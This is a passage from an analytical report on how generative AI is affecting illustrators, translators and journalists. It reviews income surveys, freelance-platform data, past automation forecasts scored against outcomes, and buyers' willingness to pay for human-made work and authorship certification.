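*How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) is the largest recent survey limited to verified professionals. It covered 378 visual artists, including illustrators, designers and tattooists. Of those who answered, 54% said AI had reduced their income, 75% said it had made their jobs or client base less secure, and 90% said it had reduced their opportunities to earn. A third had shorter deadlines. One illustrator was surviving on a single freelance contract so specific that it was hard to replace,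 and put this down to luck.

The sample almost certainly leans toward people who are angry about AI. Jiang, who is also a professional illustrator, recruited most respondents through artists' networks on social media for a study of AI's effects at work. Of the respondents, 99% disliked generative AI, 85% never used it, and more than half lived in the United States. The survey is good evidence of what these artists have experienced, but 54% is not a reliable estimate for the whole profession.

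Two Japanese surveys found much lower rates. In a survey by the Freelance League of Japan, about one in ten creative workers said they had lost income to AI (The Decoder, *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI*). In a survey of some 300 illustrators, designers and other visual creators by the newspaper *Nikkei* in spring 2026, 22% said so, and the main reason they gave was fewer orders from companies (The Asia Business Daily, *AI Impact*). The lower rates may reflect differences between countries or in how the surveys found respondents.

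Illustrators' losses vary less by market than one might expect. The design magazine Creative Boom surveyed 403 illustrators, 146 of them in Britain, for *Illustrator pricing in 2026* (2026). About 60% said AI had affected their work or income in the past year, and 12% said it had not. When the magazine split the answers by market, motion and animation had the highest share (40%) and publishing the lowest (24%). Advertising, packaging and editorial work each came in at a little over 30%. The market figures are too low to include everyone who said yes, so they probably count only those who answered "significantly".

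An earlier survey of 1,500 illustrators worldwide, with data up to 2024, found that median earnings were rising for full-time illustrators in the United States and Britain but falling for part-timers, according to The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025*. It also found that more illustrators were taking jobs outside the field. Darren Di Lieto, who wrote the survey report, thought children's publishing still looked strong. Like the translators' surveys, this one leaves out people who have already given up the work.

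Many of these artists were already struggling before AI could produce usable images. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, found that British visual artists' median income from self-employment fell by 47.5% in real terms between 2010 and 2023, to £12,500 for those whose main occupation was art. Usable image generators arrived only at the end of that period. If an illustrator has no commissions in 2026, the cause may be the decline that began when magazines started closing, or AI may have taken the work that remained, and Creative Boom's survey can't show which.

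### What freelance platforms show

*AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026) cites an early study of the freelance platform Upwork, in which Jing Liu and colleagues found that demand for writing and coding fell after ChatGPT's release but demand for image work did not. Most later studies found that demand for image work fell too. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) cites a study by Demirci and colleagues that found a 17% drop in postings for image creation. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues review research that also found double-digit declines in graphic design and 3D modelling, with the remaining jobs more complex and better paid.

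The higher average pay may reflect a move to harder work, but the average would also rise if the simple, low-paid jobs disappeared, as in Snow's account of the last gasp. Demand for image work may also have been weakening already. Plagiarism Today's *Does AI Replace Human Creators?* (2024) points out that the trend in image-related postings peaked in January 2021, though the decline sped up once the generators arrived.

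*From Producing to Validating* (2026) cites research finding that experienced, top-rated freelancers in exposed occupations lost as much as the rest, and perhaps more. A high platform rating mostly shows that a freelancer delivers what clients ask for, so it may protect an artist less than being known for work that nobody else would have made.

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) has the newest figures. It was written by staff of OpenAI and Upwork, which both have an interest in finding that AI and freelancers work well together. Art and illustration's share of Upwork postings fell by 0.14 percentage points between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while the share for video and animation rose by 1.38 points. These are shares of all postings, so they don't show whether the number of illustration jobs fell.

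Video and animation work is growing on Upwork, even though illustrators in Creative Boom's survey reported the most harm in motion and animation. Video production also became a larger part of the Upwork jobs that involve AI, so clients may want more video but less of it from people who draw every frame. An illustrator who moved into animation because the postings were growing could easily have the wrong skills.

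Freelancers who use AI may still lose work to it. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) describes interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh. Ten of the 11 in design and media used AI tools, and seven thought AI was replacing work. One designer said that a logo used to take three to five days and that AI could now make one in 15 minutes at most.

### Adobe's case for redistribution

Adobe, the company that makes Photoshop, gives a much more cheerful account. Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) argues that AI is moving creative workers to different tasks without replacing them. AI helps at the start of a project, with ideas and rough versions, and at the end, with jobs such as removing a distracting background. People spend more of their effort in the middle, choosing between versions, directing the work and dealing with clients.

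Adobe sells creative software subscriptions and AI image generation, so it benefits if creative workers stay in business and use AI. That is no reason to dismiss its findings, but its main figure is weak evidence. It reports that American job postings for creative professionals rose by 8%, from about 10,500 in September 2025 to 11,300 in April 2026. The September postings came from the job sites Indeed, Behance and Dribbble, and the April ones from a data company, Revelio Labs, because Indeed had changed its policy. The change of source alone could produce an 8% difference. The count also combines illustrators with video editors and web designers, whose prospects may differ.

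Adobe's survey of 403 American creative professionals is better evidence, at least about how they use AI. Nearly 85% felt positive about using AI for brainstorming, though 46% thought it likely to threaten their profession. Almost everyone Jiang and colleagues surveyed disliked AI. The two surveys describe different groups, because Adobe surveyed a broad mix of creative workers and Jiang's team reached many people through networks of artists who oppose AI.

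An illustrator may spend more time on judgment in each project and still have fewer projects. Some of the people Adobe interviewed were doing fewer social media jobs because clients now generated the pictures themselves and were content with acceptable ones. Christos Makridis, writing for the Association for Cultural Economics International, found no sharp early fall in pay in the artistic occupations most exposed to AI, and a clearer effect on hours than on earnings. He thinks hiring would change before pay, but his employment results are mixed. His measure of exposure also covers language models, so it may miss much of image generators' effect on illustrators.

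### Where illustrators are moving now

A recognisable style used to protect illustrators well, because a client who wanted it had to hire the person who drew that way. In March 2025, huge numbers of people used GPT-4o to turn their photographs into scenes in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio. Style now gives illustrators little protection from machines, and a famous style may give the least, because models have been trained on so many examples of it. The Association of Illustrators' *AI and the Future of Illustration* lists style imitation among the changes British illustrators already face.

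Many illustrators have moved from selling style to selling voice, meaning what they choose to draw and why. Amber Day, an art director quoted in Creative Boom's *AI and the future of commercial illustration*, finds clients more interested in message and voice because styles are now so easy to copy. *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media* (2024) offers some support from Pixiv, where it found that AI pictures could outdo middling and weaker human work but could not compete with the top artists. However, the generators were much weaker then, and the top artists also have followings, which a new illustrator with an equally personal voice does not.

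Other illustrators are moving toward ideas. Mohamed Danawi, who runs the agency Illozoo, says clients increasingly ask for illustrators who can tell stories and solve conceptual problems. But Adobe, Makridis and the polling company Gallup all found that artists use AI mainly or heavily at the early stages of a project, when they are developing ideas. A client could do the same without the artist. For now, illustrators are protected by their ability to tell which ideas are good, the same unwritten judgment that other professions have relied on.

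One creative director told Adobe that his team thinks of ideas for a client, then gives the brief to an AI system and starts over if the system comes up with any of the same ideas. This is a sensible way to find out what a machine can't yet do, but it will rule out more of the team's ideas as the machines improve.

Art direction, deciding what pictures a project needs and choosing between the results, is the job that best fits Adobe's account. Illustrators have much of the training for it, but there is little evidence that it can employ many of them. If one director can choose from 50 machine-made pictures in a morning, the client needs no more directors than before and fewer illustrators. Adobe did not measure how anyone's working time had changed. One former art director in Jiang's survey reported being fired.

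Comics and picture books have held up better, and publishing had the lowest figure in Creative Boom's breakdown. Machines can now keep a character consistent, so the protection comes from what publishers and readers will accept. An illustrator told Jiang's team that publishing clients strictly forbid AI, while advertising clients are more relaxed. But comics pay poorly. The Daily Cartoonist describes a survey of 689 British cartoonists in which almost 90% of those with income from traditional publishers earned less than the national living wage of £22,308 from comics.

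The most positive accounts come from illustrators who work by hand. Paul Ryding, who tells clients that his illustrations are handcrafted and human-made, said his 25th year as a freelancer was his best. Nikki Scioscia went back to pencil and ink for a client who wanted the pictures to be visibly made by a person. But Willa Gebbie, who paints in watercolour, had seen budgets cut and publications close, and Sasha Lsrblst was thinking of giving up after 16 years. All four were answering a magazine's question on Instagram, where illustrators have a good reason to publicise their successes.

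A buyer can hold an original drawing on paper, but most commercial illustration reaches the client as a file, where a generator can imitate pencil and watercolour. The buyer of a handmade picture is then paying partly to know that a person made it, and the illustrator may have to prove it. One artist in Jiang's survey now records the making of most pieces for fear of being falsely accused of using AI. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (2026) describes some communities for commissioned digital art where an artist suspected of using AI may have to draw in front of an audience.

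## How often work thought safe was later automated

Economists and AI researchers have also published lists of work they expected people to keep doing. These lists are easier to check than a profession's own claims because they usually include dates or probabilities. The best-known ones are now three to thirteen years old, which is old enough to compare them with what has happened so far.

### Three bottlenecks in 2013

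In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Frey and Michael Osborne argued that computers could already automate almost any task, given enough data, unless it required one of three abilities, which they called bottlenecks. These were perception and manipulation (recognising and handling objects in cluttered places such as homes), creative intelligence (coming up with things that are both new and valuable) and social intelligence (negotiating, persuading and caring for people). They thought computers were unlikely, within a decade or two, to take over occupations that depended on these abilities.

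Frey and Osborne and a group of machine-learning researchers labelled 70 occupations by hand, giving an occupation a 1 if they thought machines could do all of its tasks and a 0 otherwise. Frey and Osborne then took nine ratings of each occupation from O*NET, including its demands for manual dexterity, originality and negotiation. They fitted a statistical model to the ratings and labels and used it to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations.

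The researchers trained the model on half of the labelled occupations and tested it on the rest. It reproduced their labels well, scoring 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. This shows that they labelled the jobs consistently, but the labels could still have been wrong.

Reporters, translators and illustrators were not among the 70 occupations, so their scores come entirely from the ratings. Reporters got 0.11, and interpreters and translators got 0.38. Fine artists, a category that included illustrators, looked safer at 0.042, about the same as astronomers and roughly a ninth of the score for translators.

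None of these scores has strictly turned out wrong, because they were about machines doing the whole job. But the argument behind the illustrators' score has held up poorly. Frey and Osborne thought the main obstacle to automating creativity was stating our creative values clearly enough to write them into a program. Image generators avoided the need for this by learning from examples. Nine years after the forecast, AI was producing more than a fifth of new illustrations on Pixiv.

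"The Future of Employment" (2013) could have made a better forecast by applying its own argument about data. It argued that data makes a task automatable, and gave the United Nations' translated documents as an example. Illustrators had been putting their pictures online for years, often with captions, so they had supplied at least as much data as the translators. But the nine ratings used to forecast which occupations would be automated did not include how much of an occupation's work was already online.

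### What looked safe in 2023

Ten years later, Frey and Osborne revised their list in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*. They accepted that AI could now do many social tasks online, and creative work that recombines existing ideas. As a general rule, they thought AI could potentially do any task that people can do remotely. They still expected people to keep work that depends on meeting in person, long relationships or real novelty, as well as physical work in unpredictable places where mistakes are dangerous.

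Work that involves meeting people in person has remained the safest from automation. The main exception in the three trades is covering events that have a live transcript, such as the Las Vegas conference that RuntimeWire covered remotely.

It is harder to tell whether work based on relationships has stayed safe. Frey and Osborne's example was Amazon, which gave big brands such as Nestlé a human account manager and used AI to bargain with smaller suppliers. Even if that arrangement lasts, it protects only the few people who manage the biggest accounts.

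On novelty, they argued that AI does best when people know what they want to optimise, such as the score in a game, and that nobody can specify this for a breakthrough. They asked what prompt Marcel Duchamp could have written to get his *Fountain*, a urinal he presented as art. AI has since settled mathematical problems that had been open for decades. This counts against their conclusion but fits their reasoning rather well, because a computer can check a proof and nobody has a comparable check for conceptual art.

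Frey and Osborne wrongly thought that the limit of what language models could do "may not be too far from current models", because developers had already used much of the available text, many people expected chip improvements to slow, and GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train with no proven business to pay for it. By about the end of 2024, the leading models had outscored experts on GPQA's science questions. Frey and Osborne had allowed for "major breakthroughs", and new ways of training models to reason could count as one. The forecast can be defended on those grounds, but that wouldn't have helped anyone who had planned a career around it.

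Frey and Osborne's forecast about pay looks better. They compared generative AI to satellite navigation, which let people drive for Uber in cities they didn't know. Drivers' hourly earnings fell by about 10% when Uber arrived, because there were more drivers. The newcomers who posted large numbers of AI pictures on Pixiv fit this comparison well. Frey and Osborne also expected AI to compete with average talent rather than stars. That fits less well with the finding that top-rated freelancers lost at least as much work as others.

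### What AI researchers expected in 2016

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They asked when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller, and at least 24 people answered each question. A milestone counted as feasible once a well-funded laboratory could reach it within a year if it chose to, so the forecasts do not cover when the technology would be adopted.

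In February 2023, Levermore (2023) judged that AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones. The researchers' answers had implied about nine by then. Some of his judgments were hard to decide, and he thought the true number could be anywhere from 7 to 15.

He also calculated the forecasts' Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a milestone a 10% chance scores 0.01 if AI misses it and 0.81 if AI reaches it. The researchers scored 0.21, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50% and about 0.33 for choosing probabilities at random.

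Levermore calls the researchers' score of about 0.21 fairly good, and it would have been worse if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long or to come 1.5 times as soon. But AI reached 10 of the 32 milestones, or 31%, and someone who gave every milestone a 31% chance would also have scored about 0.21 (0.31 × 0.69) without knowing which ones AI would reach. The researchers did know something about the order, since their score worsened to 0.31 when Levermore shuffled their forecasts among the milestones. His method also rounded many of their probabilities down, which probably made their score slightly worse. Still, they succeeded mostly in judging the overall pace, which is less useful than the order to a profession choosing a niche.

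### The same forecasts after ten years

Ten years had passed since the survey by mid-2026. The table shows eight of the milestones and the median number of years researchers estimated it would take for AI to have an even chance of reaching each one.

| Milestone | Median forecast | Even odds by | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 5.5 years | End of 2021 | Not shown |
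| Translate like an untrained bilingual | 7 years | 2023 | Reached by 2024 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 7 years | 2023 | Reached by about 2023 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 10 years | 2026 | Not shown |
| Produce a US Top 40 song | 10 years | 2026 | Missed; highest known position 58 |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 30 years | 2046 | No well-documented case |
| Match the best students in the Putnam competition | 35 years | 2051 | Reached by 2025 |
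| Find and prove theorems fit for top journals | 50 years | 2066 | Reached in 2026 |

The translation milestone required only the quality of someone fluent in both languages but unskilled at translating. By 2024, machine translations outranked human ones in all three language pairs where WMT compared them. The essay milestone required an essay that would earn high marks and get past plagiarism detectors. *A large-scale comparison of human-written versus ChatGPT-generated essays* (Herbold et al., 2023) found that teachers rated ChatGPT's argumentative essays higher than those by secondary-school students. Plagiarism detectors look for copied passages, and ChatGPT mostly writes new ones.

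Making a hit song came close to being automated in the summer of 2026, when "Rubberz", a synth-pop single by the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin, reached number 58 on the Billboard Hot 100. Stereogum's *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Is The First AI-Generated Hot* (2026) describes how another producer traced the song to the music generator Treblo, partly because a snippet's filename contained the program's old name. Catlin's *So, Uh, One of the Songs of the Summer Was Made With* (2026) reports that Fenix Flexin denied for months that he had used AI, then admitted it. On 30 November, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 still gave the song's chart position as 58 in *杀入Billboard，单曲播放量3500万次，4人团队小众App正凭“免费无限”改写AI音乐？* (2026).

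The milestone was a song "good enough" to reach the Top 40, and AI may already have reached it. Milmo (2026) reports in *Partly AI-generated folk-pop hit barred from Sweden's official charts* that a partly AI-generated song topped Spotify's rankings in Sweden before it was excluded from the official chart. But AI has had a great many attempts. According to Stereogum, the streaming service Deezer estimates that 44% of the tracks people upload to it are AI-generated.

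The forecast for the song also depended heavily on how the question was worded. Respondents asked for the year in which a hit song would have a 50% chance gave a median answer of ten years away. Others, asked for the chance of a hit within ten years, gave a median of 27.5%. Forecasts for the bestseller varied too. The 2016 answers put it in 2046, 2049 or 2059, depending on how one combines them. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues asked researchers again in 2019 and got 2034 (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022).

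The researchers' forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. The Putnam is a competition for North American undergraduates, and its problems are so hard that many entrants solve none. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best student had scored 90. The researchers had not expected this until about 2051.

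They had predicted an even later date for research mathematics, a milestone that required AI to come up with theorems as well as prove them. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how quickly the work of multiplying two tables of numbers grows with their size, is exactly 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, 2026) describes the proof. Many mathematicians had expected the exponent to be 2, so the AI had to find the right statement before proving it.

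The researchers surveyed in 2016 were too optimistic about robots. Robots have folded laundry in demonstrations since at least 2024, but there is little public evidence that any can fold as quickly and neatly as an ordinary clothes-shop employee. There is also little evidence that a general-purpose robot can build any LEGO set from the instructions. The researchers expected machines to fold laundry before they could prove theorems, so someone using the survey to pick a safe career would have chosen mathematics over shop work.

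### Shrinking tasks in growing occupations

The bottlenecks of 2013 have all narrowed, according to Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Frey and Osborne had used a subtle joke as an example of something a computer would find very hard. Broady and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which people rated jokes by ChatGPT 3.5 as at least as funny as jokes by other people. They also cite a study in which language models averaged 82% on tests of emotional intelligence and people averaged 56%. (These are written tests, and a model that passes them may still be unable to calm down an angry customer.)

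Broady and colleagues then examined how American employment changed between 2019 and 2024 in the occupations where AI is most and least applicable, using scores that Tomlinson and colleagues had derived from 200,000 conversations with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Employment rose by 4%, to 8.6 million, in the 38 highest-scoring occupations that they could match, and fell by about 1% in 35 of the lowest-scoring ones. Total American employment rose by about 5% on the same government survey, so employment in the occupations most suited to AI grew about as much as in the rest of the economy.

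These trades did worse. The number of translators fell by 9% and the number of reporters by 6%. Illustrators were not in the comparison. The figure for reporters may be unreliable, because the same comparison shows a 70% rise in their average pay. The 2013 list separated reporters from broadcast news analysts, and the newer one combines them, so the figures may reflect the change in category more than any change in the work.

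Frey and Osborne's scores had some predictive value. On average, employment rose by 8% in the occupations they had rated low-risk and fell by 6% in moderate-risk occupations and 3% in high-risk ones. The number of telemarketers, whom they had given a 0.99 chance of automation, fell by half. But the number of fashion models, whom they had given a 0.98 chance, rose by 131%. In 2023 they had cited that score as an early glimpse of generative AI.

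Broady and colleagues don't claim that AI caused any of these changes. The period includes a pandemic and ends before AI agents could do much office work. Employment in the 38 occupations had fallen slightly in the last year.

An occupation can grow while machines take over its tasks. Suppose a studio makes 100 brochures a year and spends ten hours on each, four of them on drafting, for a total of 1,000 hours. If a machine does the drafting, each brochure takes six hours and the same orders need only 600. But brochures are now cheaper, and if the studio sells 200 of them, it needs 1,200 hours of work and has to hire someone, even though nobody there drafts any more.

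In general, if machines take over a share *s* of the hours, sales have to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*) to keep people's total hours the same. The studio has to sell 1.67 times as many brochures if machines take over four hours in ten, and five times as many if they take over eight. An occupation can therefore grow for years as machines take over its first few tasks, then shrink quickly when they take over most of the rest.

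Frey and Osborne give a reason to doubt that sales of writing and pictures will grow that much. People have limited time, and they don't watch twice as much television when it gets cheaper. They add that new jobs may be in a different occupation. If automatic copy-editing makes books cheaper, publishers may sell more of them and hire more people, but they won't need to hire copy-editors.

Electric street lighting changed lamplighters' work in two stages. The first electric lamps had a switch on each post, which made the job so easy that children could do it on their way to school. Then power companies began switching the lamps from substations, and the job largely disappeared. This happened without any machine that could carry a ladder or climb a lamp post, so anyone who had asked only whether machines could do a lamplighter's tasks would have wrongly concluded that the job was safe.

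### Work that people kept or took back

Commentators often predict the end of a whole occupation because AI can do one of its tasks. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people who hear that AI can read a CT scan and conclude that radiologists are finished. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, made nearly this argument in 2016, when he said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

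The ten years are now up, and hospitals still employ radiologists and train new ones. Reading scans was only part of their work, and they now spend more time on the rest. If hospitals had followed Hinton's advice, they would now be short of doctors who take more than a decade to train, so expecting automation too early can do as much harm as expecting it too late.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *See which jobs are most threatened by AI and who may be* lists several occupations that outlived predictions of their end, including radiologists, bank tellers (after the cash machine) and pianists (after the player piano). The article also treats Frey and Osborne's 2013 estimate that nearly half of jobs were at risk as a forecast that mostly failed. That is a little unfair, since they were estimating exposure rather than job losses, but many readers also took it as a forecast of job losses.

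At least one company has automated customer-service work and then returned some of it to people. In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was handling two thirds of its customer-service chats and doing the work of 700 agents. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had focused too much on cost, that quality had suffered, and that it was recruiting people again. Klarna kept the assistant. Someone who left customer service after the first announcement might have regretted it about 15 months later.

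Firms may also give work back to people because AI becomes more expensive. Ravindran and colleagues estimate that a human agent in an Indian call centre costs 8 to 20 rupees a minute, while a good voice AI costs 4 to 9. But AI companies are partly subsidising their prices. The research firm Gartner expects that by 2030 generative AI will cost more than $3 for each customer problem it resolves, which is more than many offshore agents cost. If Gartner is right, some call centres could rehire people for work that AI can do well. Most professions can't rely on this, though, because AI of the same quality has usually become cheaper.

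### The record of the three trades

Newsrooms, translators and illustrators rarely gave dates or probabilities when they called work safe, which makes their record harder to score. The table lists 14 kinds of work that they, or experts on their trades, considered safe because machines did it badly. It leaves out work protected only by buyers' preferences, laws or contracts. Machines count as adopted for a kind of work even if people still check the results.

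| Niche | Called safe | Feasible | Adopted | Displaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing routine local news | 2014 | About 2023 | Yes, by 2026 | Unclear |
| Investigations and reporting on the ground | January 2026 | Only the reading of documents | No | No |
| Analysis and explanation | January 2026 | Before 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Fact-checking | January 2026 | Partly, in 2026 | No | No |
| News video | January 2026 | Partly, by 2026 | No | Unclear |
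| Translating technical texts | 1960 | Between 2016 and 2024 | Yes | Partly |
| Correcting machine translations | Mid-1950s | Not reliably | No | Unclear |
| Translating literature | Mid-1950s | By 2026, for some books | Not shown | Unclear |
| Interpreting live speech | No clear date | Not shown | Not shown | Unclear |
| Copying paintings as wood engravings | About 1882 | By 1893 | Yes, in the 1890s | Yes |
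| Pictures with correct hands, lettering and details | 2022 | 2023 to 2025 | Yes | Partly |
| Pictures in a distinctive style | No clear date | By March 2025 | Yes | Unclear |
| Comics with consistent characters | 2022 | By August 2025 | Not shown | Not shown |
| Ideas and art direction | By 2026 | Partly | No | Unclear |

In this sense, machines have taken over five of the 14. There is no good evidence that machines are used at scale for eight others. The remaining one, analysis and explanation, could be counted either way, because readers routinely ask chatbots to explain the news but newspapers still pay people to do it. There are reasonably clear signs that people lost pay or hours in only three of the 14, and the evidence for two of those comes mostly from freelance platforms.

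Five out of 14 is 36%, but this is not the chance that a new niche will be automated. The list covers only three trades, all of which AI was likely to affect, and leaves out work such as plumbing and nursing. The percentage also depends on how the work is divided into rows. Drawing hands, lettering and following a brief share a row, although illustrators relied on each of them separately. Giving each its own row would make it seven out of 16, or 44%, without any change in the facts.

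Many of the original claims were also vague. Newspaper executives said in January 2026 that certain kinds of journalism would become more important, which is not quite the same as saying they were safe from automation. The dates for translation come from Bar-Hillel because no translators' association made such a clear statement at the time. Many illustrators plainly believed that a distinctive style would protect them, but no one seems to have announced this on a specific date.

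The largest problem is that most of the cases are censored, meaning that observation stopped before the outcome was known. Five of the niches are so recent that machines have had little time to take them over, so it is unsurprising that none of the five has clearly been automated. Of the seven with a clear starting date before 2023, machines have taken over four. These seven give a fairer comparison, but they are too few to support a percentage, and the three survivors are censored too. The same table made at the start of 2022 would have listed routine local news as a survivor, safe for more than seven years.

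## Work kept human by buyers, law or contract

Some work stays human because buyers, laws or contracts require a person, and better models don't remove those requirements. Even if a program can translate a birth certificate perfectly, the family may still want a person to do it. A government office may accept only a translation that a person has signed, or the translation agency's contract with its staff may restrict the program's use.

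### What people say and what they pay

In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for creative work by a person than for work by AI. Experiments in which people give up money or time are better evidence of how much they value human work, because survey respondents give up nothing by saying they would pay more.

*AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025) reports an experiment with 654 Americans. Everyone read the same short story, which GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. The researchers told half the readers that ChatGPT had written it and let the other half believe that Brown had. The story broke off in the middle, and readers could bid for the ending with part of a 50-cent bonus or with up to six minutes of copying out text. A computer then drew a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much got the ending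 at that price, so nobody could gain by bidding more or less than the ending was worth to them.

Readers who thought AI had written the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower, a modest but clear difference, and found it less authentic in particular. But both groups bid about 18 cents for the ending, differing by only 0.2 cents, and offered almost the same amount of work for it. Over a third of the readers said they would pay more for human writing. These readers lowered their ratings even further when they thought AI had written the story, but this belief hardly affected their bids either.

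People may choose differently in bookshops. The readers bid when they were halfway through the story and may have just wanted to know how it ended. They also bid in private, so nobody could admire them for supporting a human author, and only 50 cents was at stake.

Labels don't always affect ratings, either. *Know Your Author* (2026) labelled short stories as human, AI or neither, and found no reliable difference in how readers rated them. But with only about 250 readers, it would miss an effect as large as Abel and Johnson's about half the time. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) provides stronger evidence. It showed 1,601 Americans messages about public policy, and the label made no significant difference to how far they changed their minds, although nearly all of them believed the label.

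Readers may care who wrote something mainly when they want to know the writer. Dillion, Hester and colleagues (2026), in *The Psychology of Artistic Authenticity*, found in six studies that people see art as more authentic when it appears to reveal its creator's experiences, feelings and intentions. If so, buyers should pay a larger premium for a human-written memoir than for a human-written washing-machine manual, and almost no premium for a human translator of manuals.

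The premium also looks larger for objects that few people can own. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas describes an experiment in which people bid for art prints. Making a print exclusive raised its value by 44% if a person had made it, but by only 21% if AI had. Bidders seemed to feel that an AI picture could always be reproduced, whatever they were told about the number of copies. This finding is more encouraging for printmakers than for illustrators who send clients a file. London's Central Illustration Agency has just signed a printmaker who works in woodblock, according to aicentral's *The Market for Imperfection*.

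Sales figures suggest a bigger penalty for AI than Abel and Johnson found. Steam, a large online shop for computer games, makes developers disclose their use of AI. Notebookcheck's *Study suggests AI is hurting video game sales* reports that games with a disclosure get significantly fewer reviews than comparable games without one. Digital Citizen's *Steam Games That Disclose AI Use May Sell Far Less* puts the loss of sales at around 40% to 60% for studios with more resources and less for small ones. But games made with AI may also be worse or less advertised, so the disclosure itself may account for only part of the gap.

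### Readers' comfort with AI-made news

In a six-country survey that the Reuters Institute published in 2025, 62% of respondents were comfortable with news made entirely by people, 43% with news made mostly by people with some help from AI, 21% with news made mostly by AI under human oversight, and 12% with news made entirely by AI. If readers acted on these answers, few would choose a paper like Redazione Zero.

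*More Human or More AI?* (2026) reviews research in which readers wanted to know about AI's part in a story even if a person had checked it. But a plain "AI-generated" label makes people less likely to believe a headline, because they assume that no human worked on it. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) also found that labels made content seem less accurate, but had little other effect. Publishers who disclose their use of AI can therefore lose some trust that they would otherwise lose only if somebody found out.

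The European Union's AI Act lets publishers leave the "AI-generated" label off a text if a person has reviewed it. This gives a newspaper a reason to keep an editor, though not many editors, even if the AI's writing needs no correction.

Chris Quinn, the editor in Cleveland, dismissed the complaints about his undisclosed AI videos. Mahadevan and Holan quote him as writing that "the measure of success here is whether people watch them". Quinn is right that behaviour is better evidence than comments on Instagram, but view counts can't show whether people would watch videos they knew AI had made.

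### Proving that a person did the work

Buyers can pay extra for human work only if they can recognise it, and most can't do so reliably. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analyses an online test in which 11,123 people looked at 50 pictures, 26 of them made by AI, and judged whether a human had made each one. The median score was 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

People were also more likely to think a person had made a picture if they loved it. They thought so of their own favourite 76.6% of the time, while other people thought so of the same pictures 54.6% of the time. At least a third of those who most disliked AI art chose an AI picture as their favourite and believed a person had made it. The readers who compared translations of novels also nearly always thought a human had produced the version they preferred. A seller who hides the use of AI can therefore often collect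 the premium for human work.

Hidden AI use also costs honest sellers money. Suppose a reader will pay £12 for a novel if a person wrote it and £8 if AI did. If she thinks AI wrote a quarter of the novels sold as human-written, she will pay only £11 for one (three quarters of £12 plus a quarter of £8). An honest author then loses £1 per copy, while a dishonest one gains £3. As more authors cheat, the price falls towards £8, and honest authors earn less and less for the extra work of writing a book themselves.

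Writers' organisations are trying to prevent this with certificates. In the United States, the Authors Guild's *Human Authored Certification* lets authors certify that a human wrote the text of their book. Britain's Society of Authors launched a similar scheme in March 2026. *Human Authored* (Dillon, 2026) reports that more than 1,400 authors joined and registered over 2,000 books in the scheme's first six months. The Writers' Union of Canada opened its own scheme to almost 3,000 members in November. The Canadian label permits AI for research and outlining, so a "human authored" book may have a plot that AI planned (Entangled Text, *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels*, 2026).

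These schemes rely largely on the author's word. Books by People, a British company, asks for more evidence. Its reviewers look at the author's declaration, earlier drafts and edit history, and also use analysis software (蕃新聞, *買書還要驗明正身？*, 2026). The UK's Intellectual Property Office has registered the company's mark and approved the rules that go with it, but it doesn't check individual books. Five publishers had joined by October, and the first marked books were due by the end of 2026. Drafts are only slightly harder to fake than a finished text, since a language model can write rough drafts on request.

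Degen, who worked on the Canadian scheme, complains in *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* (2026) that critics focus too much on absolute proof. He has a point, because a label can be useful even if some people cheat, as with organic food. But cheating is harder to catch in writing, because inspectors can test food for pesticide and there is no reliable test for AI text.

Hachette withdrew the novel *Shy Girl* over suspected AI use, though its author, Mia Ballard, denies having used AI herself (Waring, 2026, *Should we label books as written by humans?*). An author's declaration that a book is free of AI is reliable only if she knows what everyone else did to the text. Austrian publishers have rejected an AI-free sticker as unworkable and instead put a duty to disclose AI use into their model contract, so the publisher at least knows whom to hold responsible.

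Some customers now pay illustrators to recreate pictures that AI made, which TechRadar's *People are now paying real artists to recreate AI-generated art* calls "human washing". A certificate saying that a person painted the result could be accurate and still mislead a buyer who was paying for the artist's idea.

### Court interpreters and certified translators

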